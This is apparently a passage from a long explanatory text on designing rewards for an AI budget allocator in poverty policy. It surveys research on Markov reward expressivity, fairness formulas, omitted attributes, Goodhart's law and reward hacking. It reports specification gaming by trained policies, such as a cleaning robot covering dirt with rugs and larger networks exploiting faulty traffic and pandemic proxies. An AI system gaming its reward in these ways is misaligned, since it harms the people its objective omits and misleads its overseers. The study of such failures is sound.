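Weighted sums are only one kind of scalar reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current step, meaning the state the allocator was in, what it did and perhaps what state followed. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

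One of their examples translates easily into budgeting. Suppose the ministry decides on district A and then on district B, and each can have a hospital or a college. The ministry wants one of each and doesn't mind which district gets which. Call the four rewards A-hospital, A-college, B-hospital and B-college. The two acceptable plans earn

A-hospital + B-college, and A-college + B-hospital.

The two unacceptable plans earn

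A-hospital + B-hospital, and A-college + B-college.

The two acceptable plans have the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable plans cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the state for district B includes what district A received, because the reward for B's college can then depend on whether A already has one.

The proof covers environments with finitely many states, policies that do not randomise, and a discount factor fixed in advance. It compares policies by their value from the starting state and ignores how a reward affects the speed of learning. Within these limits, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and nearly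 every setting included tasks that no reward could express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also prove that even when a task can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A reward that captures the ministry's wishes in its simulator may therefore fail to capture them in the country if the simulator and the country behave differently.

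Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for a scalar reward to represent it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and over lotteries between histories. Four of their conditions are the classic axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
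- Transitivity: the preferences do not go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option is best, another is in the middle and a third is worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

If a goal meets these four conditions, a scalar reward exists, but it may depend on the entire history. The reward for each step is the change in the value of the history so far. A Markov reward also requires a fifth condition, that how much better one future is than another does not depend on what came before, except that a step may shrink the difference by a discount factor. The hospital and college example breaks this condition because a college in B is better than a hospital there only if A already has a hospital.

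These conditions separate the two kinds of fairness in the coin toss example. Judging fairness by each outcome satisfies the first four conditions, so a scalar reward exists, though it usually needs memory. Judging it by average gains violates independence. The health and schooling policies tie on that measure, since the smaller average gain is 0 in both. Mixing the health policy equally with the schooling policy gives the coin toss, which scores 5, while mixing the schooling policy with itself still scores 0. Independence requires the tie to remain, so no scalar reward can represent this goal, even one that depends on the whole history.

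A firm minimum can also break independence. Suppose the ministry wants as much schooling as possible, provided that the average health gain is at least 2. Plan A gains 2 in health and 8 in schooling. Plan B gains 1 in health and 10 in schooling, so it fails the condition and the ministry prefers A. Now suppose each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by a third plan that gains 3 in health and 5 in schooling. Both mixtures meet the condition, and the ministry prefers the one with B because it gains an average of 7.5 in schooling, against 6.5 for the one with A.

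Vamplew and colleagues describe another kind of goal that a scalar cannot represent, in which one objective has absolute priority. An example would be a rule that no amount of schooling can make up for any increase in child deaths. Such a rule violates the continuity axiom. In practice, a very large weight on each death would often lead to the same choices, because the number of pupils is limited. The choices could still differ where spending changes the risk of a death only slightly.

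Whether these examples refute the reward hypothesis depends on whether rationality requires the axioms. Bowling and colleagues observe that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones only by breaking at least one axiom. A defender of the axioms would conclude that the extra goals are incoherent. But a school that fills its last places by lottery treats an even chance as valuable in itself, and few people would call that irrational. Completeness is also hard to take for granted when some citizens refuse to weigh a child's life against any number of stoves. A ministry that accepts all five axioms can use a scalar reward. Otherwise, it has to give up part of its goal or use a method that keeps the objectives separate.

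### Fairness judged on accumulated totals

A non-linear formula can serve as an ordinary reward if it applies to the situation at the end of each year. For example, the ministry can calculate the squared count from this year's deprivations and use minus that number as the reward. A non-linear formula causes problems when it applies to totals that build up over several years.

Suppose one plan produces gains on two goals of (10, 0) in the first year and (0, 10) in the second, while another produces (4, 4) in both years. If the reward is the smaller gain each year, added over the two years, the alternating plan scores 0 and the steady plan scores 8. If the reward is instead the smaller of the two-year totals, the alternating plan scores 10 and the steady plan still scores 8. Which plan ranks higher therefore depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after adding up the years.

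*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best action depends on the past. It uses a formula that sorts the objectives' totals from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Suppose the two objectives are health and schooling, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and a policy with one step left can add 1 point to either. Adding the point to whichever total is lower so far gives the higher score.

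If the totals so far are 10 for health and 2 for schooling, adding a point to schooling gives (10, 3), which scores 3 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 5.33. Adding it to health gives (11, 2), which scores 5. If the totals are reversed, adding to health is better by the same margin. When the two situations are otherwise identical, an allocator that does not know the past totals cannot tell which action is right. No fixed reward for a point of schooling is correct in both cases.

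Siddique and colleagues fix this by adding the running totals to the state. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step raises the fairness score. From (10, 2), where the score is 4.67, a point of schooling gives a reward of 0.67 and a point of health 0.33. Over the whole period, these rewards sum to the final score minus the starting score, because the intermediate scores cancel out. With discounting, the state must also include the running discount.

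The theorem applies to the average fairness of actual outcomes, but Siddique and colleagues say they aim for fairness of the average returns. The two are equal when outcomes are certain. In the coin toss, the average fairness of the outcomes is 0, while the fairness of the average returns is 5.

The extra memory can greatly increase the number of possible states. If each of two running totals can take 100 values, the number can grow 10,000-fold. With ten indicators and ten levels each, it can grow ten-billion-fold, even before the ministry tracks districts separately. Training a neural network doesn't require visiting every state, but it still requires varied experience. Siddique and colleagues added random actions when collecting their data, because a trained policy that nearly always makes the same choice encounters too few combinations of totals.

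One method leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities while it runs. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalones they eat, the adjusted policies kept the two populations more balanced than policies trained on the fairness formula from the start. The adjustment did much less in a harvesting game with four crops. One ordinary policy collected 700 points, almost all from a single crop, and 0.01 from its worst crop. After adjustment, it collected 804 points, but only 0.03 from its worst crop. The same algorithm trained directly on the fairness formula collected 483 points, including 52 from its worst crop, but another algorithm trained on the formula collected nothing from its worst crop. These are small games without people, but the crop results suggest that correcting for fairness after training may do little for an objective the policy has hardly learned to serve.

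A ministry has a good reason to include households' poverty history in the policy's state, despite the drawbacks. A reward based only on each year's poverty level treats one family that is poor for ten years the same as ten families that are each poor for one year. If the public thinks the first case is worse, the policy's state has to include how long each household, or at least each group of households, has been poor.

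### Rewarding the fall in poverty or its level

The cancellation that makes the repair work can also mislead a designer. When the reward was the yearly fall in the MPI, the slow plan scored higher in the earlier three-year comparison because the intermediate years cancelled out. Discounting can change that result. Suppose the fast plan again takes the MPI from 0.30 to 0.20 in the first year and holds it there, while the slow plan now reaches 0.15 in the third year instead of 0.18. The table compares two rewards, the yearly fall in the MPI and the negative of its level at the end of each year.

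| Reward | Discount factor γ | Return of fast plan | Return of slow plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall | 1 | 0.100 | 0.150 | Slow |
| Yearly fall | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.122 | Slow |
| Yearly fall | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.096 | Fast |
| Minus the level | 1 | −0.600 | −0.750 | Fast |
| Minus the level | 0.9 | −0.542 | −0.692 | Fast |
| Minus the level | 0.8 | −0.488 | −0.636 | Fast |

If the reward is the yearly fall in poverty, the slow plan scores 0.15γ² and the fast plan scores 0.10, so the slow plan scores higher only when γ is above about 0.816. If the reward is based on the level of poverty instead, the fast plan scores higher over three years at any discount factor.

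Most of this disagreement comes from stopping the count after three years. Over an endless period with discounting, the two returns have a simple relationship:

total discounted fall = starting MPI − (1 − γ) × total discounted level

Both rewards then rank all plans in the same order. If the fast plan stays at 0.20 forever and the slow plan at 0.15, the level reward also switches between the plans at 0.816. Rewarding the fall over three years therefore amounts to assuming that the third year's MPI is permanent.

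That may be reasonable for a new school, which will still be there in the fourth year. It is a bad assumption for fuel vouchers that expire after the last survey, and an allocator trained on the yearly fall would be rewarded for saving such measures for the final year. A level reward has the opposite weakness if the training period is short, because it ignores later effects and so undervalues schools and other slow investments. Rewarding the level over a long period avoids both problems if the simulator is still credible that far ahead.

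The discount factor then becomes a policy decision. With γ at 0.9, poverty in the tenth year counts 39% as much as poverty in the first. With γ at 0.8, it counts only 13%, and an allocator would choose the fast plan even though the slow one leaves poverty lower in every year from the third onwards. An engineer who picks 0.8 because it makes training smoother has therefore also chosen the fast plan for the country. Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, so a constant rate is a further assumption that the ministry would have to defend.

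### A small set of policies to choose from

A ministry that cannot agree on a fairness formula could train policies for many formulas and compare their results. Kim and colleagues developed a way to do this with only a few policies. They use a family of formulas called generalised means, in which xᵢ is the total reward of stakeholder *i* and N is the number of stakeholders:

M_p = ((1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

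When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the smallest xᵢ. A lower *p* therefore gives more priority to whoever has least. In the three-policy example, the balanced policy is best for any *p* below about 0.76, and a lopsided one is best above that. At *p* = 1, the balanced policy still scores 4 out of a possible 5. If the ministry would accept 80% of the best possible score and doesn't choose between policies at random, the balanced policy is good enough for every *p* in the family.

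Kim and colleagues' algorithm builds a small set of policies to cover the values of *p* up to 1. The designer first chooses α, the acceptable fraction of the best achievable score. The algorithm starts at a value of *p* so low that the best policy there is also good enough for every lower *p*. With twelve stakeholders and α at 0.9, this is about −24. The algorithm then repeatedly halves the remaining interval to find a higher *p* up to which the same policy still achieves the fraction α. It adds the best policy for this new *p* to the set and repeats the search from there until *p* reaches 1.

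The resulting set provably contains an acceptable policy for every *p* up to 1, whether the ministry judges averages or outcomes. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible reward for a single step. This limit does not depend on the number of stakeholders. The proof assumes that the algorithm can find the best policy for any given *p* and that every reward is strictly positive.

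Requiring every reward to be positive is a serious restriction for poverty budgets, since many districts will gain nothing in some years. Adding a constant to every reward removes the zeros but can change which policy ranks higher. Adding 10 to each total in the example changes the health policy to (20, 10) and the balanced policy to (14, 14). The health policy now has a slightly higher geometric mean than the balanced policy, at 14.14 against 14, whereas before the addition the means were 0 and 4.

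Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi serving four routes, simulated disaster aid for twelve groups of neighbourhoods, and a maternal health programme run by the Indian charity ARMMAN. In the health programme, the policy decides which mothers receive a call from a health worker, and the rewards favour different social groups. The table shows the worst result across the values of *p* they checked, as a share of the best available score.

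| Test | Policies in the set | Kim and colleagues' algorithm | Values of *p* picked at random | Policies picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |

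The taxi results were less even. Three policies reached 0.97, eight reached only 0.87 and ten reached 0.99. Kim and colleagues attribute this variation to randomness in training.

In all three tests, the algorithm chose from a fixed collection of already trained policies, so "best available" means the best in that collection. It searched for the best policy 43 times to build the set of four for disaster aid, and 69 times to build the set of seven for health calls. For a ministry starting from scratch, each search could require a full training run. A version that limits the number of searches reached 0.921 with four searches for disaster aid and 0.990 with seven for health calls.

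The disaster test resembles the ministry's problem, except that it uses groups of neighbourhoods instead of districts. A minister could compare which districts gain under each of four budgets and choose one without discussing *p*. But the set covers only disagreements about how much priority the worst-off should have. If the stakeholders are health and schooling instead of districts, their gains first need a common scale. For every *p* except 0, counting each health gain as ten points instead of one can change which policy is best, so the ministry would still have to decide how to weigh health against schooling.

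## What theory predicts when a dimension is left out or misweighted

The ministry may give a dimension the wrong weight, or leave it out of the reward because nobody collects the data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under fairly general assumptions, an allocator keeps taking resources from whatever the reward omits until none are left.

### A model of an incomplete reward

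In their model, the state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes. People care about every attribute, and welfare U(s) rises with each one. Resources are scarce, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with each attribute. Attribute *i* cannot fall below its floor bᵢ. The designer gives the allocator a proxy reward that depends on only J < L of the attributes. The allocator then changes the state bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the feasible states allow.

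Theorem 1 shows that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. To see why, suppose the state has settled but health, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. A slight reduction in health would free resources that the allocator could use to raise schooling, which the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy reward, so the state could not have settled.

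Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that ranks content, but their numbers apply equally well to a poverty budget. The four attributes could be schooling, electricity, health and water, and welfare is their sum. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so each extra point in an attribute uses more of the budget than the last.

The country starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), which uses all its resources and gives a welfare of 20, the most it can achieve. The ministry rewards only schooling and electricity, so the allocator moves resources out of health and water until it reaches (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The proxy reward rises from 10 to 14.1, and welfare falls from 20 to 14.1.

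If the country had started with little schooling and electricity, the same reward would have worked well for a while.

| Schooling and electricity, each | Health and water, each | Proxy reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

Most of the harm comes at the end, when the last 0.14-point gain in proxy reward lowers the country's welfare by almost 2 points. A ministry that judged the reward by its early results would have had good reason to trust it.

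### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 does not prove that the final state is bad. Suppose a point of schooling costs the same as a point of health and is always worth twice as much. A policy that optimizes a reward omitting health then spends everything on schooling, which is the best plan anyway. Neth uses an example of this form in *Against Proxy Optimization* to show that omission can be harmless.

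Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which omission becomes arbitrarily costly. For any level of welfare u, take all the states that are affordable and worth at least u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The condition is that this set is compact for every u, meaning it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is either unaffordable or has welfare below u. The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare down to u or below once the floor of a neglected attribute is low enough.

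The proof that compactness leads to this loss resembles that of Theorem 1. If the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy reward. From there, the allocator can take a little from the neglected attribute and give it to a rewarded one, provided the floor is low enough. The new state has a higher proxy reward than anything in the set, so it lies outside the set. Since it is also feasible, it must be worth less than u.

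Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more concrete sufficient condition. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra welfare from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, if welfare and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the cost of an extra unit never gets close to zero. The first requirement is plausible for most public services. Once nearly every village has a school, for example, another school does little good for its price.

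### How well the model fits a poverty budget

Poverty indicators have floors. The share of people with safe water, for example, cannot fall below zero, so the loss from neglecting water is bounded. Neth points out that Theorem 2 does not establish whether actual floors are low enough to cause harm. In one of Neth's examples, reaching (x, y) takes 2ˣ + 2ʸ units of resources, 20 units are available, and the true value is x + y, but the reward counts only x. A country that starts at (3, 3), worth 6, ends up at about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. A country that starts at (2, 2), worth 4, ends up at the same point, slightly better off. An incomplete reward may therefore help a country that was using its resources badly.

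Neth also objects that compactness rules out any measure of welfare with a lower limit. If there is a worst possible condition for a country, Theorem 2 does not apply, even though the allocator would behave the same way. A simpler argument avoids this problem. If the best affordable state keeps at least one neglected dimension above its floor, an allocator that drives every neglected dimension to its floor cannot reach that state. This conclusion is much weaker than unlimited harm, but it is still worrying for a ministry, because nobody in the country has safe water when that dimension is at its floor.

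The model also assumes that cutting one attribute always frees resources for another, but cutting health can reduce schooling too. Suppose a ministry has 10 units of money, spends *h* of them on health, and obtains

schooling = (10 − h)(1 + 0.2h)

With these invented numbers, each unit spent on health makes the school budget 20% more effective. An allocator rewarded only for schooling would spend 2.5 units on health, since that gives 11.25 points of schooling instead of 10. If the public values a point of schooling and a unit of health spending equally, the best amount is 5, twice what the allocator would spend. If the effect were 10% or less, the allocator would spend nothing on health. The spillover also protects only health spending that raises schooling, so pupils would benefit more than older people.

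Legal minimums raise the floors on neglected dimensions. If the law guaranteed 4 points each for health and water in the four-attribute example, the allocator would stop at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), which is worth 19.7 instead of 14.1. By Theorem 1, it would give each neglected dimension exactly the minimum. A law that guarantees spending instead of results protects these dimensions less, because the allocator has no incentive to spend the money well.

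### Revising the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let people replace the reward at regular intervals. At each review, the designer rewards only the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. Near the current state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in welfare, provided that the allocator does not waste resources. Without that assumption, the choice with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the allocator off at once.

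In the four-attribute example, sensitivity is highest for the lowest dimensions. A country with 2 points in both schooling and electricity and 6.78 in both health and water should therefore reward schooling and electricity. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the ministry should stop. If the next review comes too late, the allocator may already have reached 7 and lowered welfare to 16. The guarantee therefore requires the allocator to change little between reviews. This is a serious difficulty for poverty policy because most countries in the 2026 global index had no new survey.

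Another remedy is to hold every unrewarded attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy reward then equals the gain in welfare, but the ministry has to monitor the dimensions it left out, perhaps because it could not measure them. Combining the two remedies works best in theory. If the ministry always rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state.

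### Why almost every proxy can mislead

A ministry would not need to revise its reward if it could find a proxy that never ranks two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

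The paper's example is a cleaning robot with three rooms, which can be recast as three projects: a clinic, a school and a well. The ministry can fund any combination, and each project is worth 1. If the proxy leaves out only the well, it is unhackable, because leaving out one project never reverses a ranking. If the proxy counts only the clinic, it ranks the clinic alone above the school and the well together, although the pair is worth twice as much.

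Wrong weights work in a similar way. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each project as 1 is unhackable. If the well is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the clinic and school together above the well, although their combined value is only 2.5.

These safe cases depend on the ministry funding only whole projects. Suppose it can also build half a clinic, worth 0.5. The proxy that ignores the well ranks half a clinic above a whole well, which makes it hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies that choose actions at random. If the available policies include a whole region of policy space, however small, any unhackable proxy either gives all the available policies the same return or ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

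The proof relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its visit counts. On a map that plots policies by their visit counts, policies with equal proxy returns form straight lines, and so do policies with equal true returns. If the two sets of lines are not parallel, they cross, and a wedge of policies between them has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than the policy at the crossing. Limiting the allocator to policies that do well on the proxy does not prevent this, because those policies still fill a region of the map, and the lines cross there too.

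A finite menu of budgets does allow unhackable proxies that rank policies less finely or more finely than the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in the proof, which also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The paper also shows that a flawed simulator can reverse rankings even when the reward is perfect, and that a finite menu does not guarantee a simulator free of this problem. A ministry that trains its allocator in a simulator therefore faces risks from errors in both the reward and the simulator.

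Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because one wrongly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come across it. Reward hacking is therefore possible with a hackable proxy, but not necessarily likely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test, which a proxy fails if the policy that maximises it does worse than an existing reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a way to correct a proxy so that it passes this test.

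### How far an allocator can safely go

Goodhart's law is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines when this happens during training. It treats the proxy reward and the true reward as arrows and measures the proxy's error by the angle between them. At 0 degrees, the two rank all policies identically.

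A simplified example shows why the true return may rise and then fall. Suppose a point of health costs 1, a point of schooling costs 2, and the budget is 70. The public values the two equally, but the proxy gives schooling three times the weight of health. Drawn as arrows, the two sets of weights are about 27 degrees apart.

Training first moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which adds three points of schooling for every point of health. The proxy return and the true return to the public both rise until the money runs out at 10 points of health and 30 of schooling, where the true return is 40. After that, training can raise the proxy only by giving up two points of health for each extra point of schooling. It ends at 35 points of schooling and none of health, where the true return is 35.

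If the ministry knows that the angle is at most θ, it can stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step is certain not to reduce the true return as long as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy arrow)

They measure distance in visit counts. In the example, the right-hand side is 1.41. The gain per unit of distance falls from 3.16 on the first stretch to 0.45 on the second, which is below 1.41, so training should stop when the money runs out. Stopping there prevents the fall from 40 to 35 points, but it doesn't correct the weights. The public's best plan is to spend everything on health, which gives 70 points.

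In tests on small artificial environments, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, so a ministry would have to know roughly how wrong its weights could be. If the ministry underestimates that error, the guarantee no longer holds.

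*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable maximiser of an under-specified reward causes a catastrophe, while a suitably limited one can still improve on the present. An optimiser that can only make small changes to last year's budget may therefore be safer with a given poverty index than one that can redesign the whole budget.

Other formal versions of Goodhart's law concern measurement error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Which one applies depends on how common very large errors are. If an allocator chooses the programme with the highest measured gain out of thousands, and a few of the records are wildly wrong, it will probably choose a programme with one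 of those records. However, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that rarer large errors can do more damage when the errors are related to the true gains.

### Misweighting, omission and measuring the wrong quantity

A reward misweights a dimension if, for example, it gives sanitation and electricity equal weight when the public cares three times as much about sanitation. It omits a dimension if, say, it has no term for violence in the home. It measures the wrong quantity if it counts the taps the ministry installed instead of the households whose taps run.

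Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide faulty rewards slightly differently, into misweighting, "ontological" errors and errors of scope. An ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea. An error of scope measures the right thing in only some places, as a survey would if it skipped remote islands. They class a pandemic reward that ignores political cost as ontological, although it is an omission in the sense used here.

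The four-attribute example lets us compare misweighting with omission. In each row, the allocator maximises a weighted sum, while the public still values all four dimensions equally.

| Weights on schooling, electricity, health, water | Final state | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 7.56, 3.78, 3.78, 3.78 | 18.9 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16 | 19.0 |
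| 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0 | 17.3 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |

Moderate errors in the weights do little damage here, because a neglected dimension becomes cheaper to improve as it falls, so even a small weight then attracts some money. Severe misweighting can still be worse than leaving out one dimension. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among rewards that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly, some reward leads to welfare of η or less exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less. In the example, the worst state on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), worth 10, so a sufficiently lopsided reward could halve the country's welfare while including every dimension.

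Theory nevertheless gives more reason to worry about omitting a dimension than about misweighting one. Cross and colleagues show that disastrous trade-offs exist, but they don't estimate how likely a designer is to choose one. Theorem 1 applies to every reward that omits a dimension, however carefully the ministry weights the others, because nothing in the reward offsets the gain from taking resources away from the omitted dimension.

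Measuring the wrong quantity is also an omission. A reward that counts taps leaves out running water, so the allocator has a reason to maintain the pumps only if doing so produces more taps. As Neth notes, Theorem 1 applies here too, because it does not require people to value what the proxy measures. In a small simulation in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) rewarded a cleaning robot for each square that a sensor did not register as dirty. The robot covered some of the dirt with rugs and never put any in the bin.

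Even a small reward for a useful step can do great harm if the step becomes an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a model that fits pilot projects. Suppose a month of piloting has a true reward of −1, a successful launch in the following month has a reward of 20, and the ministry then waits 50 months on average for another idea worth testing. Launching each project yields a net reward of 19 every 52 months, or about 0.37 a month. If the proxy gives piloting a reward of +1, launching yields 21 every 52 months, or about 0.40 a month, while endless piloting yields 1 a month. The allocator would keep piloting indefinitely, for a true reward of −1 a month, which is the worst possible result in this model.

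Pan and colleagues found the same pattern, though in only a few experiments. The true reward fell in one of four misweighted cases and three of four ontological ones. If a ministry cannot agree on how much water matters, a rough weight is probably much better than none. In the four-attribute example, giving water half its proper weight instead of leaving it out raises welfare from 17.3 to 19.4, provided the indicator measures water rather than taps.

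## Experiments with wrong rewards in simulated public policy

Pan and colleagues trained policies on nine faulty rewards in four simulators, then scored each policy on a true reward they had also written. Their pandemic simulator is closest to the ministry's problem because its policy governs a whole population and must balance health against the economy.

### Nine faulty rewards

In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a road with simulated human drivers. In the pandemic simulator, the policy tightens or relaxes social distancing. The other two environments are Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin.

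For each faulty reward, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the simulator. Larger networks can represent more complicated policies, so size served as a rough measure of a policy's ability to exploit its reward.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
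|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
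| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size, because the larger networks had found a different way to earn the proxy reward. With the average-speed reward, for example, small networks let the self-driving cars merge from a slip road onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the highway moved faster, which raised average speed, but average journey time also rose because the passengers on the slip road were stuck. A ministry that tested only the small networks would not have seen this failure.

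These counts don't estimate how often real designers make harmful mistakes, because Pan and colleagues built all nine proxies to be faulty and chose the size of each fault. A "no" in the table also doesn't mean the fault is safe. In a separate test on Riverraid, where the reward gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward first rose and then fell during training.

A ministry that checks whether a proxy correlates with the true objective may still miss a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation from 30 simulated runs of each policy. It was clearly positive for most proxies, including some that the policies exploited. Training lowered the correlation, but it usually stayed high. Across the four simulators, only the average-speed reward had a negative correlation.

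### A pandemic policy that ignored politics

The pandemic simulator models how COVID-19 spreads from person to person, using population and infection data from Austin, Texas. Each day it gives the policy test results, but not the true number of infections. The policy can then raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, on a five-stage scale. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses, the policy observes 312 numbers and makes 192 decisions in a run.

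Giving health too little weight did no harm in this simulator. The harmful proxy counted infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political cost. Under that proxy, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. Acting early kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. But people had to live under strict rules while hospitals were nearly empty, and the true reward penalized that as a political cost. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes the goal for the same simulator and likewise lists tightening restrictions at low infection levels as something to avoid.

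The two pandemic results fit the theory that omitting a term from the reward is more dangerous than misweighting one, but the comparison is uneven. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the weights in its version of the task as 10 for infections, 0.1 for lower restrictions, 0.01 for smooth changes and, in the true reward only, 10 for political cost. The terms have different units, so their weights are not directly comparable, but the omitted term, political cost, was clearly not minor. Omitting the term for smooth changes instead might have done no harm.

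Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing, which gave the policy more accurate information about the epidemic, but the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. More accurate surveys could similarly leave a ministry no better off if its allocator used them to pursue an incomplete reward.

The pandemic policy's task is much simpler than the ministry's. It moves a single setting up or down and gets new data every day, while the ministry divides a budget into a hundred shares and may wait years for a new survey. The simulator's results are therefore weak evidence of how much damage to expect in a poverty budget. But the way the damage arose does carry over. A stronger optimiser improved both goals in its reward while worsening a third that the reward left out.

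### Who decides which reward is true

The diabetes simulator shows how much these results depend on which objective the researchers choose as the true one. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, from the point of view of a patient who has trouble paying. The larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk, but with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the extra insulin cost more than it saved.

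*Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator but swaps the roles of the rewards, so the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin and the true reward is the patient's health. A policy that spends freely on insulin to keep a patient safe therefore counts as a failure in one experiment and a success in the other. The simulator can show that the two rewards lead to different treatments, but not which treatment is right.

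The same is true of the pandemic. The larger network did well on both health and restrictions, and it counts as a case of reward hacking only because the researchers included political cost in the true reward. They included it because restrictions without visible infections may provoke unrest, but a government that cared only about lives and jobs would have preferred the larger network. A ministry could face a similar dispute if its allocator moved food to a district before a forecast drought, leaving less for districts where people were already hungry.

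### Detecting a harmful policy

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could flag harmful policies without seeing the true reward. They gave it one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results, and measured how differently another policy would act in the same situations.

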